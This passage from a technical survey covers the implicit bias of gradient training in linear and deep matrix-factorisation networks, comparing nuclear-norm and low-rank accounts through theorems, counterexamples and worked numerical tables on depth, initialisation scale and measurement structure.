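| 0.376 | (0.266, 0.266) | 0 | (1, 0.27) |
| 0.01 | (10, 10) | −200 | (1, 1.00) |

Training ends at the interpolant closest to the starting β when the last layer starts large, and keeps the starting direction of β when the first layer does. Kunin and colleagues prove the general statement for one hidden unit. If β never passes through zero and the flow fits the data, the limit minimises, among interpolants, an explicit function of |β| minus a multiple of the inner product of β with the starting direction. Both the function and the multiple depend on δ.

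For balanced networks with one output and any number of hidden units, Vega, Molinari and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization by Reparametrization*, prove that the limit exists, provided the loss at the start is below the loss of the zero function. An ordinary mirror flow is impossible here. The potential would need the matrix of second derivatives

H = (1/r)(I − ββ^T/(2r²)), with r = |β|.

At the point (r, 0), the derivative of H_22 with respect to β_1 is −1/r², and the derivative of H_12 with respect to β_2 is −1/(2r²). If H were the Hessian of a potential, these would be the same third derivative. They differ, so no potential exists. Multiplying H by √r makes the two derivatives equal and gives a mirror flow with potential (2/3)|β|^(3/2), run at a speed that depends on β. Azulay and colleagues found this time-warped form in 2021. Changing the speed does not change the path, so the flow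 still ends at the interpolant closest to the start, as measured by the Bregman divergence of that potential.

Vega and colleagues also compute where training ends. Let β* be the minimum-norm interpolant and Pβ_0 the part of the starting product β_0 perpendicular to the data. Direct training ends at β* + Pβ_0, and the balanced network ends at β* + cPβ_0, where c is close to √(|β*|/|β_0|) when β_0 is small. If |β*| is 1, a starting product of length 0.0001 can leave an error of about 0.01, a hundred times as large as in direct training.

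### Several outputs: a bias in the weights

In 2023, Varre, Vladarean and colleagues, in *On the spectral bias of two-layer linear networks*, studied two fully connected layers with several outputs and square loss. They start the last layer at zero and the first layer at √(2α) times a matrix with orthonormal columns, which requires a hidden layer at least as wide as the input. They prove that, for every α > 0, the weights converge and the final W_1 and W_2 minimise

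½|W_1|² + ½|W_2|² − α log det(W_1^T W_1)

over all pairs whose product fits the data, where |·| is the Frobenius norm. For a given product W, the smallest possible value of the first two terms is the nuclear norm of W. The third term favours a first layer with many large singular values, and it fades as α goes to 0.

Varre and colleagues show that the product of the two layers converges to the minimum-norm interpolant for every α. Their initialisation exactly satisfies the two conditions Min and colleagues give for that outcome. Changing α changes how the product is split between the layers. The result doesn't single out the nuclear norm, because the problem is ordinary regression, where one interpolant minimises every measure.

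For each singular value σ of the final product, a conservation law makes the squared singular values of the two layers differ by 2α, and they multiply to σ². The first layer's singular value is therefore (α + √(σ² + α²))^(1/2), and its remaining singular values stay at √(2α). With one output and σ = 1, a small initialisation of α = 0.0001 leaves the first layer with one singular value of 1.00 and the others at 0.014, so it has nearly rank 1. A large initialisation of α = 10 leaves it with one at 4.48 and the others at 4.47, so it has no visible structure.

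In a test with 10 inputs, 3 outputs, 5 examples and 200 hidden units, only three singular values of the first layer became significant when the initialisation scale α was 0.0001. Small Gaussian initial weights gave the same result. Training from a small initialisation is also slow. For networks with one output, Varre and colleagues prove a bound on the loss proportional to 1/(αt), where t is training time.

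### A mirror flow for singular values only

The same start gives a closed equation for the product matrix. With G the gradient of the loss in W,

dW/dt = −(√(WW^T + α²I) G + G √(W^T W + α²I)).

Kunin and colleagues derive this equation, with |δ|/2 in place of α, whenever W_2^T W_2 − W_1 W_1^T is δ times the identity and the width suits the sign of δ. They cite concurrent work by Tu and colleagues for the claim that very wide networks with Gaussian weights approximately follow the equation. At α = 0, it becomes the balanced equation from the first section.

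If σ is a singular value of W with singular vectors u and v, the equation implies

dσ/dt = −2√(σ² + α²) u^T G v.

This equation has the same form as the one for a single coordinate of the diagonal network, with u^T G v in place of g_i. The singular values follow a mirror flow whose potential is the hyperbolic entropy. This potential approaches a multiple of the nuclear norm for small α and of the sum of squared entries for large α. The imbalance between the layers therefore matters as well as the size of the product, and a network that starts at W = 0 can still behave like direct training if one layer is large.

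It does not follow that training minimises this potential over the interpolants. For the diagonal network, that step required the integral of the loss gradient to stay in the fixed span of the data vectors. Here u^T G v drives σ, and because u and v rotate during training, its integral belongs to no fixed span. Varre and colleagues note that their result does not characterise the singular vectors. For whitened inputs (X^T X = I), however, the singular vectors stay fixed and the flow of the singular values fully describes training.

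Razin and Cohen's completion problem shows that this gap is serious. With L = 2 and a balanced start at αI, the singular values follow the α = 0 version of the equation. The nuclear norm goes to infinity, although by analogy with the diagonal network a small start should make it small.

### A matrix flow that does minimise the nuclear norm

There is a mirror flow on whole positive semidefinite matrices that behaves as the nuclear-norm conjecture predicted. Its potential is the von Neumann entropy, trace(X log X − X), and in the time scale of the factorised flow it reads

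d(log X)/dt = −2G.

When the flow starts from αI, log X − log(α)I remains a linear combination of the measurement matrices, whether or not they commute. The earlier argument for commuting measurements therefore applies here to all measurements, so if the flow fits the data, the trace of X approaches its minimum as α goes to 0.

In the eigenbasis of X, with eigenvalues λ_i, the factorised flow changes entry (i, j) at the rate −2G_ij times the ordinary average of λ_i and λ_j. The entropic flow uses their logarithmic mean instead, (λ_i − λ_j)/(log λ_i − log λ_j). The two means are equal on the diagonal, so for a given G the eigenvalues change at the same rate under both flows. They differ off the diagonal, so the eigenvectors turn at different rates. For eigenvalues 1 and 10^-6, the average is 0.5 and the logarithmic mean is about 0.07, so the factorised flow turns the first eigenvector towards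 the second about seven times as fast. If the measurements commute and the run starts at αI, the off-diagonal entries of G are zero in this basis and the two flows are the same.

Berthier and Pillaud-Vivien ran the entropic and factorised flows on the same random problems. In both, the rank rose in steps, but the intermediate matrices, the order in which eigenvalues appeared and the timing could differ. In the small-start limit of the entropic flow, the matrix also keeps changing between jumps, whereas the diagonal network stays constant. They therefore advise caution in extrapolating from diagonal networks to matrix factorisation. In the 4×4 example of Li and colleagues with R = 100, the trace reached as α goes to 0 tends to 400 for the entropic flow and 20,002 for the factorised flow.

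## How the number and kind of measurements decide between the views

The nuclear-norm view and the rank view disagree only on data for which the interpolant of least nuclear norm does not also have the least rank. For vectors, where the l1 norm replaces the nuclear norm and the number of nonzero entries replaces the rank, there is an exact test. The kernel of a set of linear equations consists of the vectors that make every left-hand side zero. As Chou and colleagues explain, every vector with at most s nonzero entries is the only l1 minimiser for its own data exactly when, in each nonzero kernel vector, any s entries have a smaller l1 norm than the remaining ones. The equation x_1 + 2x_2 = 1 fails this test for s = 1 because its kernel contains (2, −1). It has two solutions with a single nonzero entry, (1, 0) and (0, 1/2), and only (0, 1/2) has the least l1 norm.

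For matrices, theorists mostly rely on a sufficient condition, the restricted isometry property (RIP).

### Many random measurements

Measurement matrices A_1, ..., A_m have the RIP for rank r if, for some δ between 0 and 1, every matrix X of rank at most r satisfies

(1 − δ)|X|² ≤ (1/m)[trace(A_1 X)² + ... + trace(A_m X)²] ≤ (1 + δ)|X|²,

where |X| is the Frobenius norm. If this holds for rank 2r, only one matrix of rank r or less can fit the data, because the difference between two such matrices has rank at most 2r and gives zero for every measurement. A stronger version, for rank 5r with δ at most 0.1, also makes this matrix the interpolant of least nuclear norm. Wu and Rebeschini put the number of random measurements needed for a d-by-d matrix at about dr, up to a constant and logarithms.

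Li, Ma and Zhang (2017), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations*, proved that gradient descent then approximately recovers the matrix. Their target X* is positive semidefinite with rank r and largest eigenvalue 1, and κ is the inverse of its smallest nonzero eigenvalue. They train X = UU^T with U square, starting from X = αI. The theorem assumes

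- the RIP for rank 4r, with δ at most a small constant divided by κ³√r log² d;
- a step size η of at most a small constant times δ;
- a small start, with √α below a constant times 1/d and also below a constant times δ√r κ.

The squared error |X − X*|² is then at most a constant times √(αd)/κ² between about κ log(d/√α)/η and 1/(η√(dκ√α)) training steps. For d = 100, κ = 1 and α = 10^-20, ignoring constants, the error bound is 10^-9 and holds from 28/η to 10,000/η steps. Unlike the commuting theorem, this result covers finite steps and a finite initialization. It does not establish where training goes after this window, although the window lengthens as α shrinks.

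The condition on δ requires about dr² log³ d Gaussian measurements. With d = 100 and r = 5, dr² is 2,500, but the log³ d factor, taken at face value, raises the requirement far above 5,050, the number of distinct entries in a symmetric matrix of this size. The theorem is therefore informative only for much larger matrices. Li, Ma and Zhang conjecture that a constant δ is enough.

Their proof compares training with the case of full observation. Each step replaces U by (I − ηM)U, where

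M = (1/m)[r_1 A_1 + ... + r_m A_m], with r_i = trace(A_i(UU^T − X*)).

With every entry observed, M would be UU^T − X*, and the rank of X would rise step by step to r. The RIP makes M act almost like UU^T − X* as long as UU^T is close to a low-rank matrix, and this approximation keeps UU^T close to low rank. The proof for commuting measurements instead confines X to a family that depends on the A_i but not on the data y.

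The argument is based on rank, but its conclusion is consistent with both views because X* has both the minimum rank and the minimum trace. Arora and colleagues made this objection in 2019.

Matrix completion lacks the RIP unless the data include every entry, since a matrix with a single 1 in an unobserved position has rank 1 and gives zero for every measurement. *A Simpler Approach to Matrix Completion* (2009) instead assumes that the matrix is not concentrated in a few entries, and proves that minimising the nuclear norm then recovers a low-rank matrix from randomly placed entries. The number of entries required is optimal up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. *Rank-1 Matrix Completion with Gradient Descent and Small Random Initialization* (2022) proves that gradient descent recovers symmetric rank-1 matrices. Successful recovery is evidence for a bias towards simple matrices, but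 it cannot distinguish between biases that would lead to the same matrix.

### When only one positive semidefinite matrix fits

*Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2020) points out that a low-rank matrix is often the only positive semidefinite matrix that fits its measurements. In that case, any method that fits the data with X = UU^T must find it, so recovery may not require a bias.

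In the smallest example, the two measurements are the diagonal entries of a 2×2 positive semidefinite matrix. If they are 1 and 0, the off-diagonal entry must be 0, so the data determine the whole matrix. In general, uniqueness requires some linear combination of the measurement matrices to be positive definite. If none is, a standard separation argument gives a nonzero positive semidefinite Z that every measurement maps to zero. Then if a positive semidefinite matrix X* fits the data, so does X* + tZ for every t ≥ 0.

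*Implicit regularization and solution uniqueness in over-parameterized matrix sensing* (Geyer, Kyrillidis and Kalev, 2018) shows when such a B is enough for uniqueness. After a change of variables that turns B into the identity, the data fix the trace, so all positive semidefinite interpolants have the same nuclear norm. If the transformed measurements also have a form of the RIP, the low-rank solution is the only interpolant of least nuclear norm, and so the only positive semidefinite interpolant. The paper applies this to random positive definite measurement matrices. *Rank-One Measurements of Low-Rank PSD Matrices Have Small Feasible Sets* (Roddenberry, Segarra and Kyrillidis, 2020) obtains a similar result for random rank-1 measurements and credits a stronger version to Kabanava and colleagues (2016). *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System* (2010) had already given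 a necessary and sufficient condition for uniqueness.

Gaussian measurement matrices have eigenvalues of both signs, so a positive definite combination appears only when there are many of them. By a standard count for random subspaces, uniqueness sets in near

m = dr − r(r − 1)/2 + (d − r)(d − r + 1)/4,

which is about d²/4 when r is small. The theorem of Li, Ma and Zhang is aimed at far fewer measurements than that, so for Gaussian measurements uniqueness does not explain the recovery that they prove.

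### Few measurements

In 2019, before Li and colleagues published their 4×4 counterexample, Arora and colleagues tested the nuclear-norm conjecture when data are scarce. They drew random 100×100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10, revealed varying numbers of entries, and trained linear networks with L = 2 and L = 3 whose hidden layers all had width 100. They compared the results with the minimum nuclear-norm interpolant, which they computed by convex optimisation.

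They measured closeness to low rank by the effective rank, which is the exponential of −Σ p_i log p_i, where p_i is the i-th singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. The effective rank is 1 for singular values 5 and 0, about 1.75 for 3 and 1, and 2 for two equal values.

With many observed entries, the minimum nuclear-norm solution was the true matrix, and training found it at both depths. With fewer entries, training reached a solution with lower effective rank and higher nuclear norm than the minimum nuclear-norm solution, and these differences were larger for L = 3.

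The initial weights had standard deviation 0.001, so the entries of the product started at around 0.00001. Gunasekar and colleagues had suggested that their own gaps might come from a start that was not small enough. If so, a smaller start should have moved the results towards the least nuclear norm. Dividing the standard deviation by 2 and by 4 instead moved the L = 2 results away from it, further towards low rank, and had no visible effect at L = 3.

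In 2021, Wu and Rebeschini added a better control by comparing gradient descent on UU^T with mirror descent based on the von Neumann entropy, which provably approaches the least nuclear norm as α goes to 0 for any measurements that some positive semidefinite matrix fits. The target was a 50×50 positive semidefinite matrix of rank 5, the measurements were Gaussian, and α ranged from 0.1 to 10^-10. With 750 measurements, the two methods' results closely matched at every α. With 250, gradient descent reached a lower effective rank and a higher nuclear norm than mirror descent once α was below 0.001. Results for matrix completion were similar.

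A matrix of this kind has 240 degrees of freedom, so 250 measurements are barely enough to determine it. By the formula above, it becomes the only positive semidefinite matrix that fits the data at about 758 measurements. The agreement at 750 is therefore weak evidence for either view, since there may have been almost no others that fit.

### An observed diagonal

The commuting theorem guarantees the least nuclear norm from a vanishing multiple of the identity, if the limit exists and fits the data. The rank can still be far from minimal, as in the earlier example of a 2×2 positive semidefinite matrix whose observed diagonal entries are both 1. Every interpolant there has trace 2, and training chooses the off-diagonal entry. Let u_1 and u_2 be the rows of U, so that X_11 = |u_1|², X_22 = |u_2|² and X_12 = u_1 · u_2. Gradient flow gives

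du_1/dt = (1 − |u_1|²)u_1 and du_2/dt = (1 − |u_2|²)u_2.

Each row changes its length but never its direction. The cosine of the angle between the rows, ρ = X_12/√(X_11 X_22), is the correlation in the initial matrix, and it stays constant. Both rows end with length 1, so the flow ends at

[1, ρ; ρ, 1]

for every α, large or small.

The final matrix has singular values 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ, so it has rank 1 only if ρ is 1 or −1. Training from a full-rank start, where |ρ| < 1, always ends at rank 2. With independent Gaussian entries and h columns in U, ρ is typically of size 1/√h, so a wider hidden layer usually ends further from rank 1. For a d-by-d matrix with ones on the observed diagonal, training ends at the correlation matrix of the starting matrix, even though the all-ones matrix also fits the observations and has rank 1.

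Ties can also occur among diagonal matrices, where the entropy term in the earlier formula breaks them. *Quotient Dynamics, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Positive Quadratic Networks* (Cheng, 2026) proves this for commuting measurements and a start at αI, and bounds the excess trace by a constant divided by log(1/α). For example, let X = diag(x_1, x_2, x_3) with x_1 + x_2 + x_3 = 1 and x_2 + 2x_3 = 1. The solutions are (t, 1 − 2t, t) for t between 0 and 1/2, and all have trace 1. The solution at t = 0 has rank 1, but for every α the flow from αI ends at t = 1/3, where the solution has rank 3.

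When the diagonal is observed, greedy low-rank learning (GLRL) can stop at a different solution from gradient flow. The top eigenvalue of Q, which is minus the gradient at zero, is tied, so the first-phase theorem of Li and colleagues does not apply. GLRL may start its first column along any unit vector. Unless that vector lies on an axis, both entries of the column grow to 1 or −1, and GLRL stops at a rank-1 interpolant that gradient flow cannot reach.

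Replacing the first measurement X_11 with X_11 + 2δX_12, for a small δ > 0, breaks the tie. Both targets still equal 1. The top eigenvalues of Q are now 1 + δ and 1 − δ, and as α goes to 0 the flow approaches a rank-1 matrix with X_12 close to 1. This matrix also has the least trace, because X_11 = 1 − 2δX_12. An arbitrarily small change in one measurement therefore changes the limit from rank 2 to rank 1, and the two views agree again. Belabbas warned that a small perturbation of one commuting matrix can take the trajectory far from the path that the commuting theorem describes.

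The change would make little difference in actual runs. With δ = 0.01 and a start at αI with α = 10^-8, training ends with X_12 near 0.2. The second direction falls to 1 per cent of the first only when α is around 10^-100.

### Cross terms and connected entries

GLRL and the flow still end at different matrices if the tie is broken another way. When the observed diagonal entries are 1 and 0.9, the top eigenvalue is unique, and GLRL passes through diag(1, 0) and ends at diag(1, 0.9). Under the flow, the rows of U still keep their directions, so the off-diagonal entries end at ρ√0.9.

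Here the theorem for later phases does not apply, because it requires GLRL's stalled matrix to be a local minimiser among matrices of the same rank. To test this, let the stalled matrix be uu^T, and let v be the top unit eigenvector of −G, with eigenvalue μ > 0. Replace u by u + εv, which keeps the rank at 1. Since Gu = 0, the loss changes, to second order in ε, by

ε²[2(u^T A_1 v)² + ... + 2(u^T A_m v)² − μ].

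The tilt introduces the cross terms uv^T + vu^T, and the squares are what these terms add to the loss. With every entry observed and target eigenvalues μ_1 > μ_2, the bracket is μ_1 − μ_2, so this tilt raises the loss and the condition can hold. If the measurements give zero for the cross terms, the tilt lowers the loss, and uu^T is not a local minimiser. This always happens when the measurements commute and training starts at αI, because u and v then lie along different axes of the shared basis.

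GLRL can then end at the wrong interpolant even when the rank is the same. Take diagonal measurements that give

2x_1 + x_2 + 3x_3 = 1 and x_1 − x_2 + 5x_3 = 0.

Both methods first raise x_3, to 3/34. GLRL next adds x_2, which now has the largest gradient, and stops at (0, 5/8, 1/8), with trace 0.75. Gradient flow from αI, with α vanishing, next adds x_1, which grew more than x_2 during the first phase. x_3 then returns to zero, and the flow ends at (1/3, 1/3, 0), with the least possible trace, 2/3. Both end points have rank 2, the lowest possible for a diagonal interpolant. This is the matrix form of the finding by Pesme and Flammarion, cited in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, that diagonal networks do not follow the greedy account.

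For matrix completion, Bai, Zhao and Zhang (2024), in *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion*, link the outcome to the pattern of observed entries. They draw a graph with a node for each row and each column and an edge for each observed entry, and call the data connected if the graph is connected. They trained two square factors from small random starts on 3×3 and 4×4 problems. Three of these differ by one entry at a time:

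| Observed rows | Pattern | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, ?), (3, ?, ?), (?, ?, 5) | disconnected | neither least nuclear norm nor least rank |
| (1, 2, ?), (3, 4, ?), (?, ?, 5) | disconnected, each block complete | least nuclear norm, not least rank |
| (1, 2, ?), (3, 4, ?), (6, ?, 5) | connected | least rank, not least nuclear norm |

The observed diagonal is a special case of complete blocks, in which each block is a single entry. For patterns of complete blocks, Bai and colleagues prove that training from a full-rank initialisation gives the minimum nuclear-norm solution in the limit as the initialisation shrinks to zero, if that limit exists and fits the data. The measurements need not commute, as in the 2×2 block in the table.

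They also tested a 3×3 matrix whose observed entries were 1, 3, 3 and 9 in the corners and 5 in the centre. Infinitely many rank-1 matrices fit these entries. Training first fitted the corners with a rank-1 matrix, then increased the rank to 2 to fit the centre. The remaining entries depended on the random seed, whereas GLRL set them to zero. The cross terms between the two blocks fall on unobserved entries, so the rank-1 matrix where training stalled was again not a local minimiser.

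In the connected problems, training consistently found a solution of the lowest rank. Film ratings are almost certainly connected, since any film that two people have both rated links them, so this case is probably the relevant one in practice. But the evidence comes from small matrices whose observed entries are all nonzero, which excludes the completion problem of Razin and Cohen. Bai and colleagues' theorem on minimum rank also assumes that training reaches the best fit at each rank before moving to the next, and they leave open why connected data should make that happen.

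## How extra layers change the path of training

Most of the exact results so far concern L = 2, but Arora and colleagues found that on scarce data, networks with L = 3 reached a lower effective rank than networks with L = 2. Extra layers leave the loss and its gradient G unchanged and affect only how fast each part of the product matrix W responds to G. For a balanced network, we can compute that response exactly.

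### The speed of a singular value

Let P_l = W_L ... W_{l+1} be the product of the layers above layer l, and let Q_l = W_{l−1} ... W_1 be the product of the layers below it. (An empty product is the identity.) The product rule and the layer equations from the first section give

dW/dt = −Σ_l P_l P_l^T G Q_l^T Q_l.

Balance removes the individual layers from this equation. Since W_{L−1} W_{L−1}^T = W_L^T W_L, the top two layers satisfy

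(W_L W_{L−1})(W_L W_{L−1})^T = W_L W_L^T W_L W_L^T = (W_L W_L^T)².

Repeating the step shows that P_l P_l^T = (W_L W_L^T)^(L−l) and WW^T = (W_L W_L^T)^L. So P_l P_l^T = (WW^T)^((L−l)/L), and similarly Q_l^T Q_l = (W^T W)^((l−1)/L).

Now take a singular value σ_r with singular vectors u_r and v_r. It equals u_r^T W v_r, and because the singular vectors keep length 1, its rate of change is u_r^T (dW/dt) v_r. In term l, the matrix on the left of G contributes a factor σ_r^(2(L−l)/L) and the matrix on the right contributes σ_r^(2(l−1)/L). The exponents add up to 2 − 2/L whatever l is, so all L terms are equal:

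dσ_r/dt = −L σ_r^(2 − 2/L) u_r^T G v_r.

Razin and Cohen used this equation, from Arora and colleagues, for their divergence theorem. If we define the pull on σ_r as −u_r^T G v_r, a pull of 1 gives the following speeds.

| σ_r | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 3 | L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.000014 | 0.000004 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.0065 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | 19 | 32 |

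Direct training (L = 1) moves every singular value at the same speed. Each extra layer slows the small ones and speeds up the large ones, so the large ones pull further ahead. Arora and colleagues saw this pattern when they completed a 100×100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,000 entries, and again on 10,000 film ratings. With more layers, each singular value stayed near zero for longer and then rose more abruptly.

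### The singular vectors

The pull depends on u_r and v_r, which also move. Li and colleagues write the motion in the basis of the current singular vectors, where entry (i, j) of dW/dt, for i ≠ j, is −u_i^T G v_j times

(σ_i² − σ_j²)/(σ_i^(2/L) − σ_j^(2/L)).

These off-diagonal entries turn the singular vectors. For L = 2 the coefficient is σ_i + σ_j, and at every depth it is positive if the singular values are distinct and nonzero. In that case the vectors can stay fixed only when u_i^T G v_j = 0 for all i ≠ j, meaning that W and G share singular vectors. Earlier work had shown that shared vectors stay fixed, and Arora and colleagues proved the converse. They did not prove that the vectors ever stop turning. In their completion experiments with L = 2, the off-diagonal entries u_i^T G v_j were small compared with the diagonal ones for as long as W kept changing.

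If σ_i = 1 and σ_j is almost zero, then σ_j hardly grows, but the coefficient is close to 1, so the singular vectors of σ_i can still turn towards the unused direction. The growth of σ_i has coefficient L, so greater depth speeds up growth relative to turning. Two networks of different depth can therefore take different paths even while both have rank 1.

### One measurement at any depth

With a single measurement matrix A, the gradient is G = rA, where r is the error. Once the singular vectors have stopped turning, the pulls on two singular values have a fixed ratio, given by the singular values of A. Let c be the pull on σ_2 divided by the pull on σ_1. Dividing one equation of motion by the other and integrating gives the relation that Arora and colleagues found:

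- for L = 1, σ_2 = cσ_1 + constant;
- for L = 2, σ_2 = constant × σ_1^c;
- for L ≥ 3, σ_2^(−(1−2/L)) = cσ_1^(−(1−2/L)) + constant.

Suppose c is between 0 and 1 and σ_1 grows. At L = 1, the smaller singular value grows in proportion to σ_1, and at L = 2 it grows as a power of σ_1 below 1. At L ≥ 3, it stays below a fixed ceiling. If both values start at α, the constant is (1 − c)α^(−(1−2/L)) and the ceiling is α(1 − c)^(−L/(L−2)), which is proportional to the starting scale for a given c and L.

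For A = diag(2, 1), y = 2 and a product that starts at αI, the vectors never turn and c = 1/2. At L = 4 the relation becomes

1/√x_2 = 1/(2√x_1) + 1/(2√α),

and training ends where this curve meets the line 2x_1 + x_2 = 2.

| α | x_1 | x_2 | Trace at L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.614 | 0.772 | 1.386 |
| 0.01 | 0.9835 | 0.0330 | 1.0165 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9998 | 0.0004 | 1.0002 |
| limit | 1 | 0 | 1 |

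The limit is diag(1, 0), the same as at L = 2. For small α, the trace now exceeds the minimum by about 2α. At L = 2 the excess was about √α/2, and the trace was still 1.049 at α = 0.01 and 1.005 at α = 0.0001. The extra depth doesn't help at α = 1, because neither singular value starts out small.

Extra layers help most where L = 2 was slowest. With A = diag(1, 0.9) and y = 1, the two-layer run from α = 0.0001 ended at about (0.73, 0.30), while the four-layer run ended at about (0.992, 0.008).

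Chou and colleagues give a bound of this kind for diagonal networks with any linear measurements that some nonnegative vector fits. Let d be the number of coordinates, all with the same positive start in every layer, and let Q be the smallest possible sum of a nonnegative solution. In terms of the product's starting scale α, the sum at the end of training exceeds Q by a fraction of at most

log d / log(Q/(dα)) at L = 2, and 2(√d − 1)/(√(Q/α) − √d) at L = 4.

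For the diag(2, 1) example with α = 0.0001, these bounds are 0.081 at L = 2 and 0.0084 at L = 4, far above the actual excesses of 0.005 and 0.0002. Much of the gap arises because the bounds must also cover near ties. To halve the bound, we must roughly square α at L = 2, but only divide it by about four at L = 4.

### Why the starting scale matters less

The same calculation explains the start of training with many measurements. While W is tiny, −G stays close to the matrix Q = y_1 A_1 + ... + y_m A_m, whose eigenvalues are μ_1 > μ_2 ≥ .... (This Q is the matrix from the section on rank, not the sum above.) From αI, the size σ_i along eigenvector i then follows

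σ_i^(−(1−2/L)) = α^(−(1−2/L)) − (L − 2)μ_i t, for L ≥ 3.

The right side reaches zero at a finite time, so σ_1 stays near zero until t is close to α^(−(1−2/L))/((L − 2)μ_1) and then grows rapidly. By that time the second direction has grown only to about α(1 − μ_2/μ_1)^(−L/(L−2)), which is proportional to α. At L = 2 it would have reached α^(1 − μ_2/μ_1).

The difference is large for μ_1 = 6.23 and μ_2 = 5.41, the eigenvalues in the experiments of Li and colleagues. The table shows the α needed to keep the second direction at 0.01 when the first reaches 1, and how long training takes to reach that point.

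| L | Required α | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 × 10^-16 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 4 × 10^-5 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 2 × 10^-4 | 5.5 |

An initial scale of 10^-4 is ordinary in practice, but 10^-16 is hardly usable. If the product in a four-layer network starts at 2 × 10^-4 times the identity, each factor starts at about 0.12 times the identity.

Deeper networks take longer to train from the same small α. From α = 10^-8, the two-layer flow takes about 1.5 units of time to reach size 1, while the four-layer flow takes about 800. Deeper networks tolerate a moderate initialization, and they therefore also need one to train in a reasonable time.

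### Deep greedy low-rank learning

Li and colleagues extend greedy low-rank learning (GLRL) to depth L, using L factors whose inner dimension equals the current rank. When training stalls, the algorithm finds the top eigenvector v of −G and increases the inner dimension by one. The first factor gets the new column ε^(1/L) v, the last gets the new row ε^(1/L) v^T, and each factor between them gets one new diagonal entry ε^(1/L). This changes the product by εvv^T, as in the original algorithm. Gradient descent then trains all L factors together. The stopping rule stays the same.

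Their main theorem covers L ≥ 3 and a start at αI. It assumes that the top eigenvalue μ_1 of Q is positive, unique and at least as large as the absolute value of every other eigenvalue. They believe that a finer analysis could remove the last of these conditions. Let W_1(t) be the path of deep GLRL's first phase, with its clock shifted as before. For each fixed t, the flow at time

α^(−(1−2/L))/((L − 2)μ_1) + t

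lies within a constant times α^(4/(L(L+2))) of W_1(t), and every eigenvalue of the product except the largest is at most a constant times α.

The first bound gets worse with depth, as its exponent falls from 0.27 at L = 3 to 0.17 at L = 4. But it compares two matrices at the same time, and at greater depth a slight change in the starting point greatly shifts the time of escape. Li and colleagues regard the size of the remaining singular values as the better measure. A second theorem therefore bounds how close the flow ever comes to the end of the first phase. If W_1(t) converges to a best rank-1 fit and a regularity condition holds, the closest distance is at most a constant times α. At L = 2, the corresponding distance is at least of order α^(1 − μ_2/μ_1).

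Neither theorem covers the later phases. Li and colleagues conjecture that in deeper networks each later phase again multiplies the unwanted singular values by a constant, while at L = 2 each phase raises them to a power below 1. If so, the advantage of depth would grow with each phase. The theorems also don't cover starts other than the identity, where Li and colleagues describe the dynamics as more complicated.

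Their experiments support the conjecture. On the 20×20 completion problem from the section on rank, networks with L = 2, 3 and 4 all passed near the stationary matrices of GLRL, and those with L ≥ 3 came much closer. The deeper runs recovered the target well from an initialization scale of about 0.001. These runs spent most of their time near stationary points, so Li and colleagues had to adapt the step size to get through them. From a scale of 10^-7, the loss dropped at very different times for different random seeds.

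Going far beyond three layers adds little further benefit. In the estimate above, with μ_2/μ_1 = 0.9, the second direction ends at about 1,000α for L = 3, 100α for L = 4 and 10α for very deep networks, so extra depth reduces the constant but the final size stays proportional to α. Li and colleagues prove that, if time is rescaled by L, the equation of motion converges as L goes to infinity. In their simulations, depths 1, 2 and 4 gave clearly different results, while depths of 16 and above gave almost the same ones.

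### Low-rank phases with every entry observed

Later phases are easier to analyse when the measurements give the whole of a positive semidefinite target. If training starts from αI, each eigenvalue of the product then follows its own equation, dσ_i/dt = Lσ_i^(2−2/L)(μ_i − σ_i), where the μ_i are now the eigenvalues of the target. At L = 2 with α = 0.01, the components of a target with eigenvalues 4, 2 and 1 overlapped. The table shows the other two components when σ_1 reaches 3.9, from the same start.

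| L | σ_2 | σ_3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

A three-layer network passes close to a rank-1 matrix during training, while a two-layer network does not. Chou and colleagues show the same sharpening with depth in networks they trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images.

*Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization* turned this picture into a theorem for gradient descent with finite steps at any depth L ≥ 2, again with every layer starting at the same multiple of the identity. The theorem measures effective rank as the nuclear norm divided by the largest singular value, a simpler definition than the one Arora and colleagues used. For the target with eigenvalues 4, 2 and 1, the best rank-2 approximation has effective rank 6/4 = 1.5. Between two explicit step counts, the effective rank of the product stays close to that of the target's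 best rank-s approximation, with a permitted error that shrinks as α and the chosen tolerances shrink. However, the first step count can exceed the second, in which case the theorem doesn't cover any steps.

Wang and Chou (2026) show in *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization* that, for L = 2, the phase exists if the s-th eigenvalue of the target is strictly larger than the next one and both the initialization and the step size are small enough. Their limit on the step size falls roughly in proportion to the scale of each factor, probably more because of the proof method than because training requires it.

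They then add symmetric Gaussian noise E to the target and train on the noisy matrix, at any depth. Noise moves each eigenvalue by at most |E|, the largest singular value of E. It also turns the eigenvectors, and it turns them further when eigenvalues lie close together. Wang and Chou assume that the clean target has distinct positive eigenvalues and that |E| is at most half the smallest gap g between them. After enough steps, the diagonal entries of the product, in the eigenbasis of the clean target, are then within about

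(1 + 4√2 M/g)|E|

of the true eigenvalues, where M is the largest singular value of the noisy target (or the starting scale, if that is larger). For eigenvalues 4, 2 and 1, the factor in front of |E| is about 24, so noise of size 0.01 could cause an error of up to 0.24. Wang and Chou also prove that the low-rank phase survives small noise. Its window shifts, and the effective rank stays near that of the clean target's rank-s approximation, with an extra error that depends on |E|.

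Chou and colleagues suggest that if the target is a low-rank matrix plus noise, stopping training early, during the right phase, may remove some of the noise.

Starting every layer at the same positive multiple of the identity also prevents the product from acquiring negative eigenvalues, just as the balanced scalar network could not reach −1. Chou and colleagues report that, for fully observed symmetric targets, starting the first layer at a slightly smaller multiple than the others lets gradient descent with small enough steps converge to the whole target, including its negative eigenvalues, at every depth.

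### Can a deep network get stuck?

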